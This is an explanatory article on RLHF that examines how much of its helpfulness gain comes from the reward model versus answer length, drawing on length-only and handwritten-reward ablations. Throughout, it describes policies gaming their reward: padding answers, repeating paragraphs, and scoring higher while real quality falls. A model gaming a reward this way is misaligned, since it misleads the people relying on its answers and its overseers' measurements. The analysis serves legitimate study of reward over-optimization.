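# How much of RLHF's helpfulness gain comes from the reward model rather than length and other surface features

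## How RLHF is trained and how its helpfulness gain is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the better of two. Developers collect many such choices, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them, and then adjust the language model to give answers that the reward model predicts people will prefer. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) lists RLHF as one of three kinds of training now used after pretraining, along with fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. He writes that RLHF largely improves style and matches hard-to-quantify preferences, with a smaller gain in capability.

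After RLHF, models usually get higher helpfulness ratings and write longer answers. Researchers disagree about how much of the increase in ratings comes from the added length.

### From example answers to a reward model

Most accounts of RLHF still follow the three-stage recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). An overview, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes the same stages but notes that companies rarely run them in a single pass and instead keep updating the preference data and reward models as they go.

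Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, on some 13,000 prompts. RLHF starts from the resulting SFT model, so that model is the right baseline for measuring RLHF's gain. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) put a small LLaMA model through the whole process. People preferred its answers to those of a fixed reference model on about 7% of prompts before any fine-tuning, 44% after SFT and 55% after RLHF, so RLHF accounts for only about 11 of the 48 points gained.

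Ouyang and colleagues next collected preference pairs by having labelers rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs of a preferred and a less preferred answer, so nine answers give 36 pairs.

The reward model learns from these pairs. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that puts out a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. To get from numbers to choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons:

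P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / ( exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) )

P is the probability that a labeler picks y₁ over y₂, and exp is the exponential function. P depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. P is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when y₁ scores 1 point higher, and 88% when it scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible.

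Reward models never fit the preference data perfectly, partly because people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and their reward models predicted the choices of labelers who hadn't contributed training data about 70% of the time. The data also include which answer labelers preferred, but not why. If the preferred answers tend to be longer, whatever the reason, a score that rises with length will fit the data better than one that doesn't.

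### The reinforcement learning step

In the last stage the SFT model becomes the policy, the model that reinforcement learning changes. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. On average over prompts and sampled answers, training maximizes

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability under the original SFT model. The logarithm is zero where the two probabilities are equal and grows as the policy makes an answer more likely than the SFT model does. Its average over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, so the whole second term is called the KL penalty. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight.

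In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They used the KL penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model saw in training. Light optimization produced summaries that people liked better. As they weakened the penalty and optimized more heavily, the predicted preference kept rising while people's actual preference fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgment. Researchers call this over-optimization.

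*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) starts from the exact solution to this objective, a policy that gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If the SFT model is equally likely to write two answers and one has a reward higher by β, this policy is about 2.7 times as likely to write that one. Only the size of the reward matters, so a paragraph of padding raises an answer's probability by the same factor as a clearer explanation if the reward model adds the same amount for each.

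The experiments on length mostly use two algorithms for this training. PPO (proximal policy optimization), which was used to train InstructGPT, needs a second network to estimate the expected reward, and it favors answers that score above the estimate. That network is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a variant of PPO that saves memory by dropping the second network and comparing each answer with others sampled for the same prompt.

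### Three things called a gain

When a paper reports that RLHF improved a model, the claim can rest on any of three measurements.

The easiest measure to compute is the reward gain, which is the average score from the training reward model after RLHF minus the average score before. Training directly optimizes this number, so a rise shows little more than that the optimizer worked.

Another measure is the gain in win rate. A judge sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks one. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks its answer. The opponent may be the SFT model or a fixed reference model, so win rates from different papers often cannot be compared directly.

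Because human judges are slow and expensive, many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that makes the choice instead. Dubois and colleagues built a widely used version with 805 test instructions and 13 simulated annotators, which they made by prompting OpenAI's models in different ways. Its choices matched the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another human, who cost 25 times as much. So on a single comparison the LLM judge was about as good as one more crowdworker, but average agreement doesn't show whether its errors consistently favor one kind of answer, such as longer ones.

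The quality gain is the improvement a user would care about, measured by human ratings or by tests with right answers. Human ratings have their own biases, but they come from the audience the model is meant to serve. Ouyang and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence, with mixed results. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). But RLHF also lowered scores on several public tests, including a reading-comprehension set and French-to-English translation, even though labelers still preferred InstructGPT's answers. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. Both comparisons are with GPT-3, so they also include any changes from SFT.

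RLHF can raise reward and win rate without improving accuracy. Suppose someone asks how many minutes to boil an egg for a soft yolk. The SFT model answers "About six minutes." After RLHF, the model still answers six minutes but adds a greeting, a five-point list about choosing a pan and an offer to help with the rest of breakfast. The reward model scores the short answer 0.5 and the long one 1.7. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives the long answer a 77% chance of being preferred, and an LLM judge also picks it. A test that checks the number of minutes marks both answers correct, so it shows no gain.

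Something similar happened in AlpacaFarm, where Dubois and colleagues trained a policy with PPO on simulated feedback. With the LLM judge, its win rate against an OpenAI model was 46.8%, up from the SFT model's 36.7%. With human judges, it scored 43% and the SFT model 44%. The margins of error are nearly two points, so this looks like no gain rather than a loss. The feedback was partly responsible, because Dubois and colleagues had deliberately made it noisy by flipping a quarter of the labels. With human judges, a policy trained on one consistent GPT-4 annotator reached 50%, and the policy trained on real human preferences reached the 55% mentioned above.

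### Surface features and longer answers

The greeting and the list in the egg example are surface features, properties that one can measure without judging whether an answer is right or useful. Length, formatting and a confident tone are also surface features, and length is the easiest to measure. A surface feature can still correlate with quality, since an answer with more information usually needs more words.

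Answers have grown longer under RLHF since the earliest work. Stiennon and colleagues saw this in 2020, even though their task capped summaries at 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). To estimate how much length mattered, they used their human comparisons to fit a statistical model that predicted the preferred summary from which policy wrote it and the ratio of the two lengths. Adjusting to equal length lowered people's preference for the RLHF summaries over human-written ones by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between RLHF and supervised learning in their larger model.

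In AlpacaFarm, the SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters and the PPO model's averaged 637. (The paper prints "tokens" after the second number, but that must be a slip because the models could write at most 300 tokens.) In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues list half a dozen papers that noticed this growth in length, and complain that researchers had largely dismissed it as an artifact of PPO. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that answers also grew with a different algorithm, standard GRPO, which doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a common chat benchmark.

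### Swapping the reward

Length and win rate rising together does not prove that one caused the other. A replacement ablation is a more direct test. In machine learning an ablation means taking a part out of a system to see what it contributed. Here researchers take out the reward model and put something far simpler in its place, such as a count of tokens. They keep the rest of the training loop (the SFT model, the prompts, the algorithm, normally the KL penalty too), train again, and compare the two gains under the same judge:

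share recovered = (W_simple − W_SFT) / (W_full − W_SFT)

W_full is the win rate after training on the learned reward model, W_simple is the win rate after training on the replacement, and W_SFT is the win rate of the SFT model. If the SFT model is the opponent, W_SFT is 50% by definition. If training on the reward model then gives a win rate of 60% and training on the replacement gives 58%, the replacement recovers 8 of the 10 points, or 80% of the gain.

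Singhal and colleagues ran this experiment with length as the whole reward and recovered most or all of the win-rate gain. There is some evidence that not every crude reward would do as well. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, to pick the best of up to 2,048 sampled summaries, with no reinforcement learning. Quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than when they used their reward models to pick.

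Even when the replacement does well, a replacement ablation shows only that a simple reward can produce a gain of a certain size. It doesn't show that the learned reward model produced its gain in the same way, since two policies can both win 58% of comparisons with quite different answers. The share of the gain that the replacement reproduces also depends on the judge, because a judge that favors long answers will rate a policy trained on a length reward higher for length alone.

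Researchers interpret the evidence in four ways. Singhal and colleagues hold that the measured gain comes mostly from length. Others think length alone is too narrow an explanation, but that a handful of simple hand-written features can largely replace the reward model. Defenders of reward models reply that these models improve quality beyond length, and can point to *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, where a modified GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no change in answer length. A fourth group argues that length is itself part of helpfulness, because longer answers often contain more information.

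## The view that length explains most of the gain

The case that RLHF mostly teaches models to write longer answers rests largely on *A Long Way to Go*, which Singhal and colleagues posted in October 2023 and revised in July 2024. In the first of their two main experiments, most of the rise in reward disappeared when they compared answers of similar length. In the second, they replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length.

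Two of the paper's side experiments suggest that the added length comes from preferences about helpfulness, which PPO passes on, and isn't just an artifact of PPO. Answers also grew when Singhal and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without PPO or a separate reward model. On one dataset, the average length rose from 100 tokens to 164. When they ran PPO with a reward model for harmlessness, answers didn't get longer.

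### Three datasets and a small model

All the main experiments start from LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. To save memory, Singhal and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They trained a separate reward model and policy on each of three datasets, whose preferences come from quite different places:

- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons in which people chose between two long answers to a general question. Answers average 169 tokens.
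- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on StackExchange. Whichever answer got more upvotes counts as preferred. Answers average 236 tokens.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of replies in multi-turn conversations, averaging 45 tokens. A language model wrote both replies, one of them under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the other counts as preferred.

Each PPO run lasted 150 to 200 steps, and longer runs of up to 400 steps generally brought no improvement. Singhal and colleagues then sampled answers of up to 256 tokens to 500 held-out prompts per dataset. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators compared these answers with the SFT model's.

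By that measure, standard PPO worked. Its answers beat the SFT model's on 58% of prompts for WebGPT, 58% for Stack and 63% for RLCD. Their average length also rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, 203 to 257 on Stack and 59 to 94 on RLCD. The Stack average is right at the sampling limit, so the sampler must have cut off nearly every answer there.

The paper includes some answers from before and after PPO, and some improved while others got worse. Asked which mixture a strong magnet can separate, the SFT model picked paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO model correctly picked iron nails and aluminum nails, then wrote a paragraph about the other options. Asked about detecting an unplugged power cord on Symbian, an old phone operating system, the SFT model gave three links, and the PPO model wrote a much longer answer about Android.

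### Comparing answers of the same length

Singhal and colleagues designed the non-length reward gain (NRG) to separate two possible reasons for a higher average reward after PPO. The policy may write better answers at every length, or it may write the same sort of answers as before but more of the long ones, which the reward model scores higher.

To compute it, they sort both models' answers into bands 20 tokens wide. Within each band they subtract the SFT answers' average reward from the PPO answers' average reward. They then average these differences across bands, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

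NRG = Σ (n_b / N) · (R_PPO,b − R_SFT,b)

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b from both models combined, N is the total number of answers, and R_PPO,b and R_SFT,b are the average rewards in that band. Dividing NRG by the total reward gain gives the share of the gain that remains at equal length.

Suppose each model answers 100 prompts, with these made-up results:

| Length band | SFT answers | SFT average reward | PPO answers | PPO average reward | Difference |
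|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–79 tokens | 60 | 0.0 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 80–99 tokens | 30 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 100–119 tokens | 10 | 1.0 | 60 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The SFT model's answers score 0.25 on average and the PPO model's score 0.80, a gain of 0.55. The non-length reward gain (NRG) is (70 × 0.2 + 60 × 0.1 + 70 × 0.0) / 200 = 0.10, or 18% of the total gain. The other 82% comes from the PPO model writing most of its answers in the longest band, where even the SFT model's answers score well.

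Singhal and colleagues report the following values for their real policies. The last three rows come from a second set of runs with three times the KL penalty.

| Run | Total reward gain | NRG | NRG as share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, standard PPO | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack, standard PPO | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD, standard PPO | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |
| WebGPT, high KL penalty | 0.20 | 0.03 | 15.1% |
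| Stack, high KL penalty | 0.67 | 0.37 | 56.5% |
| RLCD, high KL penalty | 0.61 | 0.12 | 19.1% |

The shift to longer answers accounts for 73% to 98% of the reward gain on WebGPT and RLCD, and a bit less than half on Stack. Singhal and colleagues also found that making an answer 40 tokens longer often raised its reward by more than PPO did within a length band. On RLCD, a fifth to a quarter of the gain remained among answers of similar length, so the 2024 version slightly overstates the result when it says that PPO's improvements "disappear" on two datasets under that condition. The description is fair for WebGPT.

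The 2.0% for WebGPT is the most striking number in the table and also the least reliable. The SFT model's answers averaged 100 tokens there and the PPO model's 230, so few length bands contain answers from both models, and only those bands can be used to calculate NRG. NRG therefore depends on the SFT model's longest answers, which are probably to complicated questions, and the PPO model's shortest, which are probably to simple ones. If the reward model scores answers to simple and complicated questions differently, that difference could raise or lower NRG. Stack has the same problem, since most PPO answers there ended at the length limit.

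The runs with a high KL penalty were meant to fix this by keeping the policy closer to the SFT model, which should make the lengths overlap more. This worked on WebGPT, where the average answer was only 120 tokens long. The NRG share rose from 2% to 15%, mostly because the total gain fell by three quarters (NRG only rose from 0.02 to 0.03). So 15% is the safer figure for WebGPT, and it still attributes 85% of the gain to length. On Stack, the stronger penalty hardly increased the overlap, because answers still averaged 250 tokens. On RLCD, they averaged 97, slightly longer than under standard PPO.

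Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack looks so different because its SFT answers were already close to the length limit, so PPO had little room to gain reward by lengthening them. They add that technical questions may depend more on features other than length. If the first explanation is right, the 53% is partly a result of the limit, and length might have accounted for a larger share if answers had had room for 500 tokens.

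Under NRG, gains from anything that accompanies length also count as length gains. For example, if the reward model scores longer answers higher because they contain more facts, that gain is still attributed to length. These results concern the training reward, while the second experiment uses win rates.

### Making length the whole reward

In the replacement ablation, Singhal and colleagues used the reward

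R(y) = 1 − | len(y)/L − 1 |

where len(y) is the length of the answer in tokens and L is a target length. Up to the target, the reward is just len(y)/L. Past it, the reward falls again at the same rate. With a target of 156, an answer of 100 tokens scores 0.64, one of 156 tokens scores 1, and one of 212 tokens scores 0.64 again. The prompt doesn't appear in the formula, and neither do the words of the answer, so 156 tokens of nonsense would also score 1.

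They tuned the target length L separately for each dataset to make answers longer without letting them run on, and chose 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. (The 2023 version gives 200 for Stack, but 250 looks right, because the SFT model's answers already averaged 203 tokens.) On WebGPT, 156 was also the maximum length during training, so the policy never lost reward there for writing too much. The tuning gave the length-only reward some help, because choosing a sensible target adds a little human judgment about what makes a good answer.

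The next table gives average lengths and win rates against the SFT model. Its last two rows add a length-only run without the KL penalty and a baseline without reinforcement learning, in which Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest.

| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 tokens, 50% | 203 tokens, 50% | 59 tokens, 50% |
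| PPO with learned reward | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| PPO with length-only reward | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| Length-only, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of 8 SFT answers | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

On WebGPT, the learned reward gained 8 points and the length-only reward gained 6, or 75% as much. The length-only reward gained 9 points on Stack, compared with 8 for the learned reward (112%), and 14 on RLCD, compared with 13 (108%). Each reward gained a total of 29 points across the three datasets.

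These percentages are imprecise. The standard error of a win rate of 58% on 500 prompts is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 500), or about 2.2 points, which gives a 95% margin of a little over 4 points either way. That is half of the gain on WebGPT and Stack. Each share has an error like this in both its numerator and its denominator. If the errors are independent, the 95% range for the share runs from roughly 20% to 190% on WebGPT, from 50% to 270% on Stack, from 70% to 170% on RLCD, and from about 70% to 145% for the three datasets together. The true ranges are probably somewhat narrower, because both policies faced the same SFT model on the same kind of prompts and some of the sampling error cancels out. But the calculation covers only the error from sampling prompts, and repeating the PPO runs with new random seeds could move the results further. The 75% and the 108% are therefore too uncertain to quote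 as measurements, though the totals make it unlikely that the length-only reward recovered less than about two thirds of the gain overall.

The 2023 version includes a comparison missing from the revised table. Singhal and colleagues put the length-only policy directly against standard PPO, and it won 48% of the time on WebGPT, 43% on Stack and 48% on RLCD. The SFT model won 42%, 42% and 37% against the same opponent. Standard PPO's win rate against itself is 50% by definition, so we can use these numbers to recalculate the share of PPO's gain that the length-only policy reproduces. The share is 75% on WebGPT and 85% on RLCD, much as before, but on Stack it drops from 112% to about 12%.

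Some of that drop must be noise, since it depends on differences of a few points. But 43% is about three standard errors below 50%, so standard PPO probably did write better answers than the length-only policy on Stack, at least according to the judge. Stack is also the dataset where more than half of the reward gain remained at equal length. The learned reward may have taught the policy something there that a comparison with the SFT model doesn't show. The evidence that length explains nearly all of the gain is stronger for WebGPT and RLCD.

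### Shorter answers that won more often

The judge may be biased toward long answers, as Singhal and colleagues warn. Dubois and colleagues found that both their simulated annotators and their crowdworkers preferred longer answers. But the judge doesn't reward only length, because win rates don't rise with length on two of the datasets in the table above.

On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, no better than an ordinary SFT answer. The length-only policy wrote shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, and won 56%. Standard PPO used almost twice as many tokens as the length-only policy and won 58%, a difference within the margin of error. The gap between the longest of eight and the length-only policy was larger on RLCD, where the longest of eight averaged 117 tokens and won 52%, while the length-only policy averaged 98 and won 64%.

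Stack is the exception. Every method that lengthened answers there produced answers of 248 to 257 tokens and won 57% to 59% of the time. Keeping the longest of eight samples, with no further training, achieved 7 of the 8 points that standard PPO gained. A judge whose only criterion was greater length would produce about the same results.

For WebGPT and RLCD, though, the length-only policy must have changed in some way besides length, and that other change seems to have improved the win rate, even though the reward measured only length. On WebGPT, the policy added only 18 tokens to the average answer, while the longest-of-8 baseline added 41 without raising the win rate. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show that longer answers win more often because they are longer.

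Singhal and colleagues think the KL penalty explains why a policy rewarded for length doesn't just repeat itself or add filler. The SFT model would be unlikely to write such an answer, so the penalty for it would be high. The policy would incur a smaller penalty by doing what the SFT model does when it gives a long answer, such as describing things in more detail.

The runs without the penalty give this some support. On RLCD the length-only policy's win rate fell from 64% to 51% without it, and answers grew to an average of 163 tokens, well past the target of 120. On WebGPT the win rate fell from 56% to 53%, which could be chance, and on Stack it barely changed. So the penalty clearly mattered on one of the three datasets. Singhal and colleagues suggest that it helped by leading to more descriptive answers, but they didn't test this. They could have counted the facts in each answer or had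 people read the two sets of answers side by side.

The hypothesis also has a theoretical difficulty. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, a length-only reward raises the probability of two equally long answers by the same factor, so a detailed answer and a rambling one keep their relative odds. Picking the longest of eight samples has the same property, since it also ignores everything but length. So in theory both methods should give the SFT model's usual mix of good and bad answers at any given length. The KL penalty can stop the policy from drifting into nonsense, but it can't make a 118-token answer better than the 118-token answers the SFT model already writes.

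Two things could explain the gap. The longest of eight samples may often be one where the SFT model went off track and kept going, so the baseline could be worse than its length suggests. Alternatively, the trained policy may be far from the exact solution. With a target of 156 tokens and the paper's penalty, that solution makes an answer about five times as likely for every 10 extra tokens up to the target, so most answers should be close to 156 tokens long, but the real policy averaged 118. Something other than the balance of reward and penalty could have improved the policy during training. For example, reinforcement learning may have made it less random, so that it made fewer mistakes when sampled. Singhal and colleagues sampled at a fairly high temperature (the setting that controls randomness), where a small model makes many mistakes. Sampling from the SFT model at a lower temperature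 would test this. If that also won 56% on WebGPT, the length reward would explain much less of the gain.

### Sufficiency and attribution

In the length-only experiment, a length reward with a KL penalty was enough, for these datasets and this judge, to produce a gain about as large as the one from the learned reward. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, open preference data, answers of at most 256 tokens and a judge built on GPT-4 and older OpenAI models. Singhal and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to larger closed models. It may not carry over to longer training either, since Kim and Seo (2024) found in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* that a length-only reward stops helping after 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then does harm. Results with newer models also look different. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports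 that correcting for length and formatting lowered the win rates of models trained on open-ended prompts by only 2.4 to 2.9 points and did not change their ranking.

Attributing the gain to length is a stronger claim, because it means that the learned reward model raised the win rate by making answers longer. Equal scores can't establish this, because the length-only policy might win by giving more detailed answers to open-ended questions, while standard PPO might win by answering more factual questions correctly, as in the magnet example.

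A simple first check would be whether the two policies win on the same prompts. A better one is to remove length from the learned reward and retrain. If the gain remains, length wasn't necessary for it. Singhal and colleagues came close to this on Stack, where they trained a reward model on length-balanced data. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the SFT model, and the judge still preferred them to standard PPO's, so on that dataset, at least, a policy could do well without writing more.

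The table has results for picking the longest of eight samples, but it would also help to have them for picking the one the learned reward scores highest. Dubois and colleagues ran a similar test with the same SFT model that Singhal and colleagues used for WebGPT and RLCD. When a reward model trained on human preferences picked the best of 16 samples, the win rate with human judges rose from 44% to 51%. The prompts, judges and opponent were different, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with the 48% and 52% for the longest of eight. Still, the result suggests that the reward model's scores contain useful information that a token count lacks. In a separate measurement, though, best-of-16 answers were about twice as long as ordinary ones, so length may have contributed to this gain too.

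The NRG analysis comes closer to attributing the gain because it examines the policy that the learned reward produced, but it explains gains in reward, not in win rate. On WebGPT the two experiments agree. Standard PPO gained most of its reward by writing longer answers, and a length-only reward achieved nearly the same win rate, which is good evidence that length was the main thing the policy learned from the reward model on that dataset. On Stack the results conflict, since more than half of the reward gain remained at equal length, yet almost any method of lengthening answers matched PPO's win rate against the SFT model.

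Singhal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that RLHF with their reward models might still improve answers in other ways, and that judges who prefer longer answers aren't necessarily mistaken, since those answers are often more informative. The 2024 version gives more weight to a criticism that holds however much of the gain comes from length. A reward model takes tens of thousands of comparisons to train, so it ought to clearly beat a one-line formula that ignores the question, but it didn't on any of the three datasets when each was compared against the SFT model.

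## The view that a few simple features can replace the reward model

Kim and Seo agree with Singhal and colleagues that a short formula can replace a learned reward model, but they disagree about what it must include. In Kim and Seo's experiments, rewarding length alone helped at first and then did harm. The formula kept working only when it also accounted for relevance and the type of question.

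In reverse reward engineering, researchers write a reward by hand, train a policy on it with PPO, and check at intervals how a gold reward model scores the policy's answers. The gold reward model is a stronger model that plays no part in the training and stands in for true quality. If the gold score keeps rising along with the handwritten reward, they count that reward as a success. If the gold score falls while the handwritten reward still rises, the policy is over-optimizing, and they add another feature to the reward.

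### Building the formula

The final version uses four features:

- Length is the number of words in the answer divided by 100.
- Non-repetition is the share of the answer's three-word sequences that are distinct.
- Relevance compares the answer with the question. Contriever, an open model built for document search, turns each text into a list of numbers, and the relevance score is the dot product of the two lists.
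- Reference similarity makes the same comparison between the answer and a reference answer from the dataset.

GPT-4 sorts the questions beforehand. "How can I make a good first impression?" is open-ended, while a question about the number of films in a franchise is closed-ended. The reward depends on the type:

open-ended: length × non-repetition × relevance

closed-ended: non-repetition × reference similarity (rescaled to the same range as length)

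In an invented example, the open-ended question is "What can I do with stale bread?" and the answer is "You can make croutons. You can make breadcrumbs. You can make French toast." The answer has 13 words, so its length score is 0.13. It has 11 three-word sequences, but "you can make" occurs three times, so only 9 are distinct and the non-repetition score is 9/11, or 0.82. With an invented Contriever relevance score of 0.9, the reward is 0.13 × 0.82 × 0.9 = 0.096.

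Now suppose the policy gives the whole answer twice. Length doubles to 0.26, non-repetition falls to 11/24, and the reward rises slightly to 0.107, assuming the same relevance. A third copy lowers it to 0.104. Repetition soon stops raising the reward but hardly reduces it, because length times non-repetition is nearly the same as the number of distinct three-word sequences divided by 100. A 100-word answer with little repetition and the same relevance would score about 0.87, nine times the original score, even if the extra suggestions were bad.

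For closed-ended questions, the formula leaves out length. In the soft-boiled egg example from the first section, a reference answer would be something like "six minutes", so the greeting and the list about choosing a pan would probably make the response less similar to the reference and lower its reward.

### Five thousand steps instead of four hundred

Kim and Seo started from two SFT models. They trained one from LLaMA-2-7B on 161,000 answers that people had preferred in Anthropic-HH, a public set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and took the other from AlpacaFarm. They ran PPO for up to 5,000 steps with each version of the reward, and every 500 steps they used the gold reward model, StarlingRM-34B, to score answers to 805 test prompts.

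When length was the whole reward, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell for the rest of training. The table gives the rank correlation between the handwritten reward and the gold score across the evaluations. A correlation of 1 means the gold score was always higher when the handwritten reward was higher, and −1 means the gold score was always lower.

| Reward | Anthropic-HH | AlpacaFarm |
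|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × non-repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Full formula with both question types | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Length and relevance each failed in much the same way when rewarded without the other. Each correlation comes from only about ten evaluations of a single run, so the increase from 0.86 to 0.97 could easily be luck, but the increase from −0.66 to 0.86 is too large for that. The measure also shows only whether the gold score kept rising, not how far it rose, so a reward that improved answers slightly but steadily would get a perfect 1.

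Kim and Seo present the failure of length as contrary to Singhal and colleagues' finding. The two results are easier to reconcile than that suggests. Singhal and colleagues never trained for more than 400 steps, so they would have stopped while the gold score was still rising. (A step need not involve the same amount of training in both set-ups, so the numbers don't line up exactly.)

The rewards also had different shapes. Singhal and colleagues' reward peaked at a target length and fell beyond it, whereas Kim and Seo's rose by the same amount with each added word, without limit. With the KL coefficient of 0.2 that Kim and Seo started from, the exact solution to the RLHF objective makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely for every 20 extra words. Their length-only policy averaged 351 tokens, up from 126 for the SFT model. When asked why turkeys became the official food of Thanksgiving, it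 wrote the same paragraph about turkeys twice in a row.

So a length reward may be safe if it has a sensible target length and training stops early. Neither paper reports a 5,000-step run with a target length, which would show whether the target or the early stop matters more.

### Against learned reward models

Kim and Seo also compared their formulas with open reward models on benchmarks that use GPT-4 as the judge. The next table gives win rates on AlpacaEval against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. It also gives average answer length for the Anthropic-HH policies and scores on Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks, for the AlpacaFarm policies. These scores measure word overlap with reference answers.

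| Reward used in PPO | HH: win rate | HH: tokens | AlpacaFarm: win rate | AlpacaFarm: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 15.9% | 126 | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| UltraRM-13B | 28.0% | 213 | 34.1% | 28.8 |
| StarlingRM-34B | 29.1% | 220 | 44.0% | 17.3 |
| Length | 16.9% | 351 | 24.1% | 7.4 |
| Length × non-repetition | 20.3% | 285 | 41.6% | 13.1 |
| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 23.2% | 305 | 41.5% | 22.6 |
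| Full formula | 23.4% | 243 | 37.2% | 34.9 |

On Anthropic-HH, the full formula recovered 62% of the gain from UltraRM-13B and 57% of the gain from StarlingRM-34B. On AlpacaFarm, it recovered 128% and 67%, respectively. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so UltraRM-13B's lead on Anthropic-HH is about two standard errors, and the formula's lead over it on AlpacaFarm could be sampling noise. StarlingRM-34B clearly beat the formula on both datasets.

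The formula scored higher than UltraRM-13B on two other benchmarks. On Vicuna-Bench it won 76.9% of comparisons with the SFT model, compared with 73.8% for UltraRM-13B, and on MT-Bench it scored 4.4 out of 10 to UltraRM-13B's 4.2. But each benchmark has only 80 questions, which gives the Vicuna-Bench figures a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

Whether a formula can replace the reward model also depends on which reward model it would replace. Kim and Seo tested two weaker ones, OpenAssistant's and SteamSHP-XL, both trained partly on human preferences. Policies trained with them on Anthropic-HH had AlpacaEval win rates of only 19.1% and 19.6%. A policy trained with length times non-repetition, a formula that does not use the question, did about as well, at 20.3%.

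Length alone recovered 8% of UltraRM-13B's gain on each dataset, far less than Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward recovered. Some of that shortfall probably comes from how Kim and Seo chose their checkpoints. They kept the one with the highest training reward, but the length reward kept rising after quality had peaked, so they presumably tested a policy from well after that peak. A checkpoint from step 1,000 might have looked much better.

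On AlpacaFarm, Kim and Seo's policy trained on length times non-repetition had a win rate of 41.6%, achieving 88% of the gain from StarlingRM-34B and beating the full formula. However, its task score fell from 34.9 to 13.1, while the full formula kept the score at 34.9. Some of that fall occurred because extra words reduce overlap with a short reference even when the response contains the right answer. But a long answer is also less helpful to someone who asked for a short one. Asked for three antonyms of "laureating", a policy trained without the closed-ended branch listed "decorating", "dignifying", "honoring" and several more, which were too many words and mostly wrong. The policy trained with the full formula gave three real antonyms.

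StarlingRM-34B did nearly as badly on the tasks, scoring 17.3. It raised the win rate the most but halved the task score, so using a strong learned reward did not prevent this problem.

Learned rewards can also go wrong in ways that have little to do with length. When asked how to learn a language in an hour a day, the policy trained with UltraRM-13B recommended a "Method of Feigned Passivity" in which the learner pretends not to understand anything. The policy trained with the full formula suggested a textbook, an app and daily practice. Kim and Seo chose these examples, so the examples don't show how often such failures happen.

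The formula also worked with stronger starting models. Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, two chat models built on LLaMA-2, each gained 5 to 6 points on AlpacaEval. However, the gold score leveled off after about 5,000 steps for the smaller model and 2,000 for the larger.

### Where the formula gets its content

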